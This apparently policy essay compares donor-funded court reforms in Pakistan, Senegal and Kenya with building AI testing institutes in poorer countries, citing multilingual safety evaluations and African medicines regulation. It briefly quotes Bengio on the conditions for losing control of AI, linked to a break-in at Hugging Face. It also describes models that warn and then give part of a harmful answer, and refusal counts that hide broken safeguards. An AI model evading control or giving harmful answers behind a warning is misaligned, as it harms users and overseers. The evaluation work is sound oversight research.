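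An AI institute can prepare for the end of a grant by saving part of it. If a donor gives $10 million over five years and the institute spends $1.6 million a year, $2 million remains at the end. That would pay for another 15 months, about long enough for the government to include the institute in its next budget. Many grant agreements require recipients to return unspent money, so the institute would have to negotiate the right to keep it before signing.

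### Young institutes and fast models

AI makes the mismatch in timing worse. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to write those rules during negotiations. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, with several other models in between. If an institute takes ten years to become reliable and developers release an important model every six months, twenty such models will come out in the meantime. Knowledge of any one model will soon be out of date, so the institute should build skills that last, such as designing a test, keeping good records and defending a finding against a company's lawyers.

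AI companies also pay for those skills. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic advertised safety research posts in San Francisco from about $315,000, not including shares. The UK institute's top salary, roughly $190,000, was about 60% of Anthropic's lowest. India's whole safety allocation, less than half a million dollars a year, would pay for about one and a half of the Anthropic posts. A poorer country cannot compete on salary, but it can hire people who want to stay for other reasons, and have two people learn each test to prepare for losing some of them.

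Many people will object that AI is too urgent for this patience. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led forum, calls for widely accepted frameworks and standards "at the earliest opportunity". It cites a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The count relies on news reports, so part of the rise reflects more coverage, but the concern is reasonable. Checks on whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, can't wait 41 years for the rule of law to develop.

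Urgency is a good reason to open an institute soon, but a weaker reason to give it every duty on the first day. A wrong approval can do more harm than no approval, because a ministry that would have been careful may stop checking. AI tools may shorten the learning period, since one tester with good software can now run tests that used to need a team. But they cannot make a court trust the institute or a minister accept an unwelcome result, and elsewhere that trust and acceptance took decades to develop. For dangers that cannot wait, such as attacks on power grids, a government should rely on the agencies that already handle them.

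The order below follows Shah's advice to start with small cases and Wood's to choose tasks with few steps. The timings are guesses.

| When | Task | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Test chatbots in local languages for one ministry | Mistakes are cheap, and staff can repeat the test |
| Years two and three | Test small AI systems before public bodies buy them | Results now matter, but no single contract is worth a legal battle |
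| After two years of meeting its deadlines | Give evidence to regulators that can impose fines | Companies will challenge the methods in court |
| Much later, and probably with other countries | Approve or block the most capable models | Opponents are powerful, and companies control access |

This plan's weakness is that it addresses the gravest risks last, just as the largest debts would have come last in India. Ministers will also want to announce the task in the last row first, because it sounds the most impressive. A law could require the institute to meet its deadlines for one task before it takes on the next, instead of fixing dates in advance as Indonesia did.

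## Legal reforms with measured gains

Researchers have measured the gains from a few legal reforms well enough to estimate their size and explain why they happened. Most of these reforms dealt with delay, perhaps because courts record dates, which lets researchers measure it. In Senegal, a four-month limit on one stage of a lawsuit shortened that stage by almost 30%, though a deadline did little for India's bankruptcy tribunal.

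### A loan to Pakistan's courts

In December 2001 the Asian Development Bank agreed to finance Pakistan's Access to Justice Programme, then the largest foreign-funded justice reform in Asia. Most accounts put the sum at $350 million, though *Multilateral Development Banks and Law and Development Projects in Asia* (Nanwani 2016) lists items that add up to about $322 million. The programme was meant to reform courts and police nationwide. In 2002 the government tried out faster case handling in 6 of the country's 117 districts.

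The economist Matthieu Chemin tested the effects of this pilot in *The Impact of the Judiciary on Entrepreneurship* (2007). He followed 875 district judges from 2001 to 2003 and compared the change in the number of cases decided in the pilot districts with the change in other districts. This method, difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected all districts alike, such as a nationwide rise in lawsuits. He estimated that the reform led judges to decide about a quarter more cases. Using labour surveys, he also found that it encouraged people to seek loans and led more of them to leave unemployment or paid jobs to start businesses. The link between courts and entrepreneurship is plausible because a supplier who expects a court to make customers pay can more safely sell on credit.

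In the journal version, Chemin (2009) estimates that the rate at which new firms appeared rose by 50%, and that this raised Pakistan's GDP by 0.5%. The judges had received more training but no new reward for working faster.

These effects are very large for a reform that had barely started. The study covers many judges but only six pilot districts, so anything else that happened in those districts at the time would look like an effect of the reform. Chemin also puts the programme's cost at 0.1% of GDP, which implies an economy of $350 billion. At market exchange rates, Pakistan's economy was roughly $75 billion in 2002, so the cost was closer to 0.5% of GDP, about the same as the estimated gain. Comparing the two is also imprecise because the money paid for police reform and work in districts outside the pilot as well.

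The lender judged the programme less favourably than Chemin did. In 2009 the bank's staff rated the court reforms successful and the police reforms partly successful. They rated a loan for training and advice unsuccessful because the government had used less than 17% of it. Two years later the bank's independent evaluators agreed that the programme as a whole was "partly successful", but they lowered the staff's ratings for effectiveness and impact, partly because the staff had offered too little evidence. The programme had taken nearly eight years instead of three, and the bank had learned only after the programme began that Pakistan's provinces, not its central government, ran the police. The evaluators asked for a full study of the results as soon as convenient, but Nanwani could find none as of March 2014.

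Chemin's data end in 2003, so they cannot show whether the gains lasted. *Assessing the Efficiency of the District Courts of Pakistan* (Saeed 2020) provides the best evidence on that. It reports the courts' clearance rate, which is the number of cases decided in a year as a percentage of the number filed. When the rate is below 100%, the backlog grows. At 90%, a court that receives 10,000 cases a year adds 1,000 to its backlog annually. Pakistan's rate passed 100% for a time during the reforms, but it was around 90% for most of the years from 2002 to 2014.

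Saeed thinks the reformers added judges, buildings and pay but did not change outdated procedure or poor case management. The number of district judges rose from 1,362 in 2001 to 2,061 in 2008. But Nanwani records that some district courts improved their case management and cut the age of their cases from 15 years to as little as three, so better methods probably reached only part of the country. UNDP's *Pakistan en route to ensure timely and affordable justice through mediation* (2024) cites a backlog of about 2.14 million cases in 2022.

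Politics also overtook the programme. General Pervez Musharraf, the military ruler whose government had asked for the loan, imposed emergency rule in November 2007 and removed senior judges. According to an opinion piece in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, 63 of 95 judges refused to accept his terms. Lawyers protested across the country until the judges got their posts back in 2009. A year later, a commission made up mainly of judges took over the selection of senior judges from the president. Mehmood (2018), in *Judiciary's Achilles Heel*, estimated the effect of this change using judges' mandatory retirement dates, which determined when each court received judges chosen in the new way. He found that courts became more independent of the government and decided cases faster. The change probably did more for judicial independence, one of the loan's stated aims, than the loan itself.

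### Four months for pre-trial hearings in Senegal

A civil or commercial lawsuit in Dakar has two stages. In the pre-trial stage a judge collects evidence and hears the parties' requests for more time, and in the decision stage a panel of judges rules. Before a decree of August 2013, the pre-trial stage lasted 157 days on average, more than two-thirds of the case's total length. The decree required judges to finish this stage within four months and allowed them to reject a case at the first hearing if the evidence was too weak.

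The court's six chambers began applying the decree at different times between November 2013 and March 2014, so Kondylis and Stein (2021), in *The Speed of Justice*, could compare chambers already working under the new rules with chambers that had yet to start. Their data covered all 5,297 civil and commercial cases that entered the court between January 2012 and June 2015. The pre-trial stage became 46 days shorter, and the share of cases that met the four-month limit rose by 24 percentage points, from 49% to about 73%.

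Judges achieved this partly by using their new powers. They rejected more cases at the first hearing (up 17 points) and sent more well-prepared cases straight to a decision (up 9 points). They also became 48% more likely to set a strict final date when a party asked for more time. Judges who had been slow before the reform applied the decree as much as those who had been fast.

The researchers looked for signs that faster judges had become more careless. Panels did not send more cases back for missing evidence, and decision hearings did not become slower or more numerous. Written judgments were no shorter and cited as many articles of law. The losing parties were no more likely to say they would appeal. None of these signs measures whether the judges were right. A long judgment can be wrong, and a small trader may give up a sound claim after a judge rejects it at the first hearing. Claims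 for payment averaged about $135,000, so many of the people using this court were not poor.

Another weakness is that all six chambers changed over within five months, which leaves little time to compare early chambers with late ones. 3ie, which catalogues evaluations, classes the 2018 version of Kondylis and Stein's paper as an interrupted time series, a before-and-after comparison with many points in time. This design is weaker than an experiment, but the change was large and coincided with the decree.

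Using tax records, the researchers also estimated that a firm's monthly revenue falls by 3.2–5.0% for every 100 days its case spends in pre-trial, so saving 46 days would be worth about 1.5–2.3% of monthly revenue. In a survey, firms said they would pay 50% more in legal costs for the new speed. Only 277 of the 2,154 firms with cases answered, and 133 of the firms the team looked for no longer existed, so the survey may have missed the worst-affected firms.

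How the reform began is as useful as its results. According to the World Bank's *What gets measured gets done*, it started at a workshop where Senegalese officials asked where cases got stuck. Nobody could tell them, because the court's database recorded only the date each case arrived. The research team typed in the paper files, hearing by hearing, and found that the delay built up in the pre-trial stage. The justice ministry then wrote the decree to deal with that stage, and used the results again when it drafted a 2017 law creating commercial courts. Kondylis works for the World Bank, which funded the wider reform project, so a check by an outside team would be welcome.

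### Two trials in Kenya and one in London

Kenya's courts provide stronger evidence because researchers assigned them to groups at random. In *Data Science for Justice*, Chemin, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that used each court's records to identify the main causes of delay and recommend remedies. Some courts received this information, some received it and were also held accountable for acting on it, and some received nothing. Information plus accountability shortened cases by 22%. Workers and employers also signed more written labour contracts, perhaps because a contract is worth more when a court will enforce it soon. These are short-term results, and Pakistan's experience is a reason to check them again after five or ten years.

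In another Kenyan trial, Aberra and Chemin gave randomly chosen farmers legal aid in land disputes. According to Bosio (2023), in *A Survey of Judicial Effectiveness*, those farmers worked 15% more days on their land than farmers without the aid, invested 21% more, obtained 56% more credit and produced 42% more. More secure land rights gave them more reason to invest in the soil.

A pilot of court-referred mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides to settle, showed little benefit. Between April 2004 and March 2005 a county court in central London referred 1,232 civil cases, chosen at random, to mediation. Hazel Genn and her colleagues found that only 14% of these cases had settled through mediation ten months after the pilot ended. Mediation had little effect on how long cases took, and those that failed to settle and went back to court cost an extra £1,000 to £2,000. Most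 cases in the pilot were personal injury claims, so the result may not hold for other disputes, such as those between business partners. Mediation is still popular in court reform projects, including an EU-funded one that UNDP now runs in Pakistan.

### What the wider research supports

Bosio, who works at the World Bank, reviewed about 25 years of research on court reform. She concludes that large reforms tend to succeed in periods of what she calls extraordinary politics, when a war, a scandal or the prospect of joining a group such as the EU makes old arrangements hard to defend. Kenya began its court reforms after the violence that followed the 2007 election. Vietnam reformed its courts and prosecution service after a crime boss, Năm Cam, turned out to have influence over senior officials. She advises reformers to stick to small changes in procedure in ordinary times. For example, Belgian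 courts decided cases faster after a law set binding timetables for each side's written arguments, and time limits at each stage of a case reduced delays in India.

She finds much less support for the things donors often buy. Extra judges helped in Poland's commercial courts, but when Israel added judges, the existing ones slowed down so much that the courts decided no more cases than before. Higher pay and larger budgets have no consistent effect either. In Papua New Guinea, foreign aid between 2003 and 2007 paid for bigger court budgets and better buildings, but the courts worked little better. A study of 22 Egyptian courts over nine years found that a 2007 reform had not markedly raised the rate at which they resolved cases.

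Extraordinary politics is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time, which weakens the theory. Bosio lists Mexico among the countries where public anger over crime led to a major reform, but she also cites research showing that Mexico's new court procedures increased crime in the places that adopted them first. She suggests that such setbacks happen when reformers misjudge the moment. Because the theory can explain both outcomes, it doesn't help much in predicting either. Evidence from Senegal, Belgium and India gives stronger support to her advice about small procedural changes.

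The evidence has only partly settled an older argument about whether legal reform is worth funding. *The Relationship between Law and Development* (Davis and Trebilcock, 2008) describes optimists who think that law affects a country's development, that deliberate reform can change a legal system, and that reformers can tell which changes will help. Mild sceptics accept that law matters but doubt that reformers know what to change. Stronger sceptics think that history, politics or culture will defeat most attempts. The most radical think that law hardly matters, because families, business networks and reputation can keep people to their promises without it. Japan's economy, for instance, grew fastest while its government kept the number of lawyers very low.

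The law professor Kenneth Dam argues that governments have to make decisions about law every day and cannot wait for proof. Davis and Trebilcock answer that the money for legal reform could instead go to other things, such as vaccines and primary schools. In 2008 they judged that the research gave modest support to optimists about legal reform but was "highly inconclusive".

The results from Senegal and Kenya show that a rule or a stream of information can change what judges do within a year or so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that culture will defeat every reform. They are weaker evidence that law drives development. Firms in Dakar lost revenue while their cases dragged on, but that finding covers only firms that were already in court. The farmers' gains in Kenya are better evidence that law matters, and they came from helping people use existing law. The radical sceptics still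 have a point where few people use state courts, because making those courts faster would do little for most people with disputes. Bosio cites research finding that in Burundi and Zimbabwe more than 90% of disputes over family matters, petty crime, property and inheritance go to customary courts, where village elders tend to favour men.

### Starting from a problem

Senegal's officials began with a question about their own court, an approach close to one proposed by critics of isomorphic mimicry. *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, sets out four principles. Local people should define the problem instead of importing a standard solution. Their superiors should let them experiment and depart from the plan. They should learn quickly from each attempt instead of waiting for a final evaluation. Many kinds of people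 should take part, so that the result is workable and has support.

Suppose a benefits office finds that people wait 90 days for an appeal decision. Its staff might guess that missing documents cause most of the delay. For a month, two clerks phone appellants on the day their appeals arrive to ask for anything missing. If the wait falls to 70 days, the office extends the calls to everyone and looks for the next cause. If nothing changes, it has lost a month of two clerks' time and can test another guess. A conventional project might have spent three years buying a new computer system before anyone found out whether it shortened the wait.

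The evidence for the method as a whole is still thin. Its three inventors argue for it mainly from the failures of standard projects, not from a comparison of agencies that did and did not use it. The Senegal case supports only the first principle, because the ministry issued one decree for the whole court and did not revise it every few months. The Kenya case supports fast feedback, but a computer program, not the staff, picked out the problem. The method is also hard to test, because it looks different in every office and its supporters can always say that a failed project did not really follow it. A funder could test it fairly by inviting agencies to apply for this kind of help, choosing half of them by lottery, and comparing both groups two years later on measures agreed in advance.

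### What the successes have in common

The reforms with the clearest gains each dealt with one countable problem, and the officials who had to change could do so on their own authority. The table uses these two features to compare them with some reforms that disappointed.

| Reform | One problem that people could count | Officials could act on their own authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal, pre-trial decree | Yes, days before a decision | Yes, judges could reject a case or close the stage | 46 days shorter |
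| Kenya, information for courts | Yes, each court's main causes of delay | Largely | Cases 22% shorter |
| Pakistan, pilot districts | Yes, cases decided | Yes | 25% more cases, but backlogs later grew nationally |
| Pakistan, police reform | No, a general change in policing | No, the provinces ran the police | Partly successful |
| Papua New Guinea, court aid | No, budgets, buildings and incentives together | Unclear | Little improvement |
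| London, mediation | Yes, length of cases | No, both sides had to agree to settle | Little effect on length |
| India, bankruptcy tribunal | Yes, days to resolve a case | Partly, judges could not add to their number | Deadlines missed |

A clear measure was not enough in London or India. A Senegalese judge could end the pre-trial stage even if a lawyer wanted more time, but a London mediator could not make anyone settle. India's judges also had a deadline, but they each had hundreds of complex cases and no comparable way to clear them. A deadline seems to work when officials also have the power and time to meet it. The Pakistani case shows that a gain can fade once attention and funding shift elsewhere.

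The table is small and easy to read too much into. Bosio warns that the research covers only reforms that governments adopted, and that she found no studies of reforms that weaken courts. Reforms with good data are also unusual, because an agency that keeps careful records is probably better run than most. Researchers and donors also have more reason to write about successes. If 30 of 100 reforms work, and researchers evaluate half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, they would publish 15 successes and 7 failures, and a reader would conclude that about two-thirds of reforms work. The two features in the table may cause success, or they may partly be what makes a reform easy to study.

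### An AI task with the same features

One oversight task that fits this pattern is checking the AI assistants that courts use. Judges and clerks with large backlogs have reason to want help reading files and finding the relevant law. A lawyer can count the main failures by checking whether each answer is right and whether the statute it cites exists. A court can also decide on its own authority not to use a tool.

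Language models can get the law wrong, especially outside English. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of small language models on Bangladeshi law, reports that even the best of them got most questions in Bangla wrong under strict marking. Some answers confidently cited laws that did not exist. Larger commercial models would probably do better, which is a reason to test whichever product a court is offered.

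An AI assistant can also be useful if court staff help to design it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with court lawyers and judges in the United States to design an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts give when the person being sued does not respond. The assistant checks each case against a list of legal requirements and quotes the relevant passages in the file so that a person can verify its advice. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it. Busy clerks may check the quotations less carefully than students with plenty of time.

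A court in Dhaka or Nairobi could first test an AI assistant on 200 questions from its own past cases and have two lawyers mark the answers separately. If 10 of the 200 answers cited a law that did not exist, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 9%, and the court could decide whether that was acceptable given that a clerk must look up every citation. If it went ahead, it could introduce the assistant one chamber at a time, as Senegal did with its decree, but choose the order by lot. It could then compare chambers on how long cases took and how often higher courts overturned their decisions. The judges would learn from their own cases whether the tool helped, and could withdraw it if it did not. They would not control the chatbots that people without a lawyer consult at home before coming to court.

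## How AI oversight differs from court reform

Courts in Senegal and Kenya got faster partly because judges could change their own procedures. An AI regulator has much less control over the systems it oversees when they come from foreign companies. But some of its work needs far fewer people than a court system does. Lessons from donor-funded legal reform therefore apply better to some parts of AI oversight than to others.

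### Ten experts or thousands of officials

*Solutions When the Solution is the Problem* (Pritchett and Woolcock, 2004) sorts public tasks by whether they need discretion and whether they are transaction-intensive. A task needs discretion when officials have to judge each case on information that nobody can fully specify in advance, which also makes it hard for a supervisor to tell whether they judged well. A task is transaction-intensive when it involves many separate dealings, usually face to face.

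Setting interest rates takes a lot of judgement but few transactions, and "10 smart people" can do it. Vaccination takes thousands of transactions but little judgement, because nearly every child of a given age needs the same injection. Police officers and judges deal with individual conflicts every day, which takes many transactions and a lot of judgement. Pritchett and Woolcock think governments have the most trouble with this kind of work, because large bureaucracies run on routines and it is hard to reduce to routines.

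One organisation can have several of these tasks. A central bank sets interest rates through a small committee, but it may also supervise banks, which takes repeated judgement, and run a clearing house, which is mostly routine. AI oversight divides in a similar way.

| | Few transactions | Many transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Much discretion | Setting interest rates; deciding whether a model is safe enough for hospitals to buy | Settling disputes in court; finding out whether lenders, employers and clinics use AI fairly |
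| Little discretion | Publishing a standard form; listing the documents an AI supplier must submit | Vaccinating children; registering AI systems and checking that chatbots carry a label |

Testing models takes few people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two models in ten languages by nine members of the measurement network. It lists 46 contributors, about five per member. Some of the work was routine, such as reviewing the roughly 1,400 answers per language that the two models gave to a full set of 699 questions.

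Policing the businesses that use AI is a much larger job. Suppose 5,000 businesses in a country use AI to lend, hire or treat patients, and an inspection takes one officer five days. With 220 working days a year, an officer could inspect 44 businesses, so inspecting all of them every year would take about 114 officers. The officers would have to judge whether a lender had refused someone unfairly, and their managers would struggle to tell a careful inspector from a lazy or bribed one, as court reformers did with judges.

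A testing institute has less direct power than a central bank. When a central bank raises its lending rate, commercial banks pay more to borrow from it whether or not they agree, but a test result has no effect until someone with power over the model or its buyers acts on it.

### Foreign companies and shared risks

A court can summon people in its own country and seize their property if they ignore a ruling. A developer in California can refuse to give a small country's institute access to an unreleased model, and may have no office or assets in that country. Even the US government relies partly on consent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of early June asks developers to voluntarily let federal agencies test models for 30 days before release.

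Companies with local customers are easier to regulate, as Nigeria's fine on Meta suggests, although Meta then threatened to withdraw its services. An institute can also test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download and run them. But if it finds a serious fault, neither the institute nor the developer can recall the copies already downloaded.

Donors have more at stake in AI than they had in courts. A slow court in Lahore mainly harms Pakistanis and affects donor countries only indirectly, through trade or diplomacy. A dangerous AI system can harm the donor's own citizens. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio on the conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present in the break-in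 at Hugging Face.

This shared risk could make funding last longer. Pritchett and Woolcock count the campaign against polio among the clear successes of centrally run public services. It succeeded partly because vaccination needs little discretion, and probably also because polio crosses borders, so rich countries gained from stopping it elsewhere. But donors will pay most readily for work on whatever threatens them, which makes local ownership harder to protect. An institute in Nairobi, for example, may find money to test whether models help with biological weapons but none to test credit scores.

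### Fast models and portable tests

A rule of court procedure can last for decades, but an AI test result may be out of date within a year. For example, one of the two models in the joint test was Google's Gemma 2, but by autumn 2026 researchers working on African languages were testing Gemma 4.

Fast change also has advantages. Researchers who study a court reform have to wait for cases to end, while a tester can put the same questions to a new model within days. A developer can correct a fault in an online model for every user at once, whereas a change in how Pakistan's district courts worked had to reach more than 2,000 judges.

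Tests are also easier to copy than legal culture, since donors cannot send a country independent judges the way institutes can share software. The institutes in the joint exercise put their questions and scoring on Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with almost the same settings.

Even so, a copied test can suffer from something like the transplant effect. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations were not enough and testers had to adapt questions to each culture. For example, leaving English names in a translated question made the test less effective.

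Running a test also takes computing power and access to models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined who controlled these resources in twelve African evaluation projects and the measurement network's three published joint tests. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning its computing power, data, funding and model access. Where African researchers designed a test but did not control its infrastructure, they had at most partial independence.

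In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and marked test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any models, but they worked from published documents, so Kenya may have been able to do so. They found a similar division among the network's members, most of them rich, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. CEPED's professors in Brazil depended on their American funders in much the same way.

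### Whether to leave frontier models alone

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build AI. He writes mainly about middle powers, roughly the more advanced economies outside the United States and China.

His main evidence is the EU, which has a far larger market than most countries but has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act. He expects developers to ask the US government to help them escape any rule that becomes a real burden. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is effective, but doubts that it adds enough to California's AI law to justify the effort. He sees even less hope in the United Nations, which cannot force a great power to accept limits.

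Leicht also thinks the chance to regulate quietly has passed. The GDPR became established when technology rules attracted less political attention, but the US government now watches for foreign rules that affect its AI companies. Trying anyway uses safety advocates' limited staff and money, and they lose credibility at home when they ask a government to spend its influence on the world's behalf.

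He wants them to help governments prepare for criminal misuse of AI, develop defensive technology and protect people's incomes as revenue moves to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview that Tom Reed published, Leicht goes further, proposing that allied democracies build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is roughly 400 times the cost of Kenya's five-year AI strategy, so the proposal offers poorer countries little.

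Many governments still want limits on frontier models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados in November, the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for such control. However, these appeals do not resolve Leicht's doubts about whether Washington would agree.

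The work Leicht recommends, governing how thousands of businesses use AI, takes both judgement and a large number of officials, the combination that defeated many court reforms. A government that follows his advice may move from a task it can perform but has no power to enforce to one where it has that power but too few capable officials. Germany may have enough capable inspectors, but Malawi probably does not.

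Some harms from using AI also originate in the model. A clinic in Kano can supervise its nurses, but it cannot easily repair a chatbot whose safeguards barely work in Hausa. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which its developer controls. A single test of the model may reveal a fault that inspectors would otherwise have to find separately at each business using it.

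A ministry can test models and use the results to choose between products, which governs use without trying to control developers. A developer may also voluntarily fix a fault that testing finds, because the repair costs little compared with building the model. Leicht's objections apply mainly to binding rules on developers, so a small institute could accept them and still test the models its own country uses.

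### What local testers can find

Foreign institutes can test AI models for dangerous abilities without help from anyone in Nairobi, but they may have nobody who can judge an answer in Wolof. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, the UN Panel's November brief reports weaker safeguards in some languages and substantial performance gaps in many under-represented ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, finds that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

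In the joint test by the nine network members, both models' safety results in every language were within about 10–15% of their English results. These averages can hide odd behaviour, though. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then part of a harmful answer anyway. A program that only looked for warnings might pass such an answer.

The gap can be much wider in African languages. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) prepared about 2,000 questions, half of them harmful, in each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa and isiZulu. Native speakers checked the questions. Ten AI models answered them, and another model scored the answers out of 100. The table gives results for five of the ten.

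| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

The first two are commercial models that customers access through their developers, and the other three are open-weight. The small gap for GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that developers can make safeguards work in these languages. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, so its judgments may be biased in Luna's favour. In the joint test, the institutes chose a judge from a different family to avoid this bias.

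The open-weight results matter for poorer governments because small models of this type are cheap to run. According to Xinhua, the UN Panel considers adapting open models with rented computing power and local data to be one workable option at modest cost. A ministry that did so without testing safeguards in local languages might save money but get a much less safe system. Azime and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, a small filter that labels requests as safe or unsafe and performs about as well as models up to 30 times its size.

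Their project also depended heavily on foreign companies. Many of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network for African language technology, but an American model generated the questions, Google's software translated them, and Google's charitable arm helped fund the work. Native speakers could correct the translations but had no way to keep the tools available if a company withdrew them.

The people checking a model's answers matter, as a study of Hausa shows. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful requests, which looks like a perfect result. But the AI judge rated 481 of the refusals (96.2%) as low quality and only two (0.4%) as high quality. The model often failed to engage with the Hausa request at all. It gave no harmful answers because it could barely write Hausa, so it could start giving them as its Hausa improved.

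Counting refusals is therefore a form target, because a model can score perfectly without working safeguards. A foreign tester who relied on the count would have passed this model, but a Hausa speaker who read a few answers would have seen the problem.

Local knowledge also helps with harms that have little to do with language. Orembo points out that many safety proposals assume formal jobs that leave records. For example, a lending system that relies on payslips might work well in Finland but turn away most market traders in Nairobi. Testing for this takes people who know how the traders earn and borrow, so a foreign institute would need to hire them.

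### Which lessons carry over

The verdicts below apply to a country without a frontier developer. The table marks a lesson as partly carrying over if it applies to only some parts of AI oversight.

| Lesson from legal reform | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure results, not the existence of a law or agency | Fully | An institute can open, and a model can refuse every harmful request, without making anyone safer |
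| Give someone the power to act on findings | Fully | A test changes little unless a regulator or buyer can reject the system |
| Find out who in the country wants the reform and would pay for it | Fully | Donors worried about their own safety may fund priorities that local people do not share |
| Protect posts and rules from capture | Fully | AI companies control access to models and may offer testers training and jobs |
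| Adapt what you copy | Partly | Scoring tools transfer easily, but questions and enforcement powers need local work |
| Allow decades for institutions to develop | Partly | A few testers may become competent within years, but inspectors of businesses may need as long as judges |
| Choose problems that officials can fix themselves | Partly | A ministry can stop using a chatbot but cannot retrain it |
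| Reward governments for changing their laws | Not for controlling frontier developers | A government can accept the reward and still have no power over a company abroad |

The comparison is least certain on time, because public institutes for testing advanced AI are only a few years old and nobody knows how long one in a poorer country would need to earn the trust of courts and ministers. Rewards could still persuade a government to regulate its own use of AI, much as access to the EU's market and data helped spread data protection laws.

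## A national institute, an existing regulator or a shared body

A government with little money can oversee AI through a stand-alone institute, a new unit in a working regulator, such as the telecoms, banking or data protection authority, or a body shared with other countries. AI institutes are too new to show which arrangement lasts, but medicines regulators have a longer record. *Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* describes how some African countries run theirs as separate legal bodies and others as departments of the health ministry. The continent now also has a shared agency.

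African medicines regulators are also in a similar position to an AI institute, because they mostly have to judge products that foreign companies designed and made abroad. Africa imports about 94% of its medicines, according to *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* (Maluleke, Malan and colleagues, 2026).

### How WHO rates medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) rates national regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. The tool's more than 260 indicators cover nine functions, including approving medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples and tracking side effects. At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the system performs part of its essential work. At level 3, it is stable and works well as a whole. At level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving.

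A regulator can score itself, but only WHO's assessors can award a level. They list the gaps, the regulator carries out a plan to close them, and the assessors check again. WHO (2025) reported that 45 of the 47 regulators in its African region had scored themselves, but only 15 had been formally assessed. Vandy, Samai and colleagues (2026) warn against treating self-scoring and formal assessment as equivalent in *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*.

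Tanzania reached level 3 in 2018 and Ghana in 2020. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt, Zimbabwe, Rwanda, Senegal and Ethiopia followed, and in August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country at that level, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). Some ratings cover only certain products. South Africa's, for example, covers only vaccines.

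Ghana took six years to move from WHO maturity level 1 to level 3, according to *Africa’s Regulatory Transformation*, a blog post by the consultancy Sathguru. The Herald's *Zim among six African countries to reach WHO Maturity Level 3* reports that WHO first assessed Zimbabwe in 2021 and confirmed level 3 in May 2024. In July 2026 Zimbabwe became the first African country to reach level 4 (Manyasi 2026, *What China’s biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe*). Only Singapore, South Korea and Saudi Arabia had reached that level earlier, according to Sathguru's *Zimbabwe’s MCAZ Achieves WHO Maturity Level 4*.

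Zimbabwe went from a first assessment to the top level in five years, but it has regulated medicines since 1969. Rwanda is a better guide for a government starting from nothing. It set up its regulator in 2018, according to Rwanda FDA's *Business Plan for Financial Sustainability 2021–2025* (2022). WHO's formal assessment began in December 2022 and ended with level 3 in October 2024, about six years after the agency opened. European agencies helped through a project that, according to the European Commission, included staff training, changes to the legal framework, a procedure for qualifying inspectors and a plan for the laboratories.

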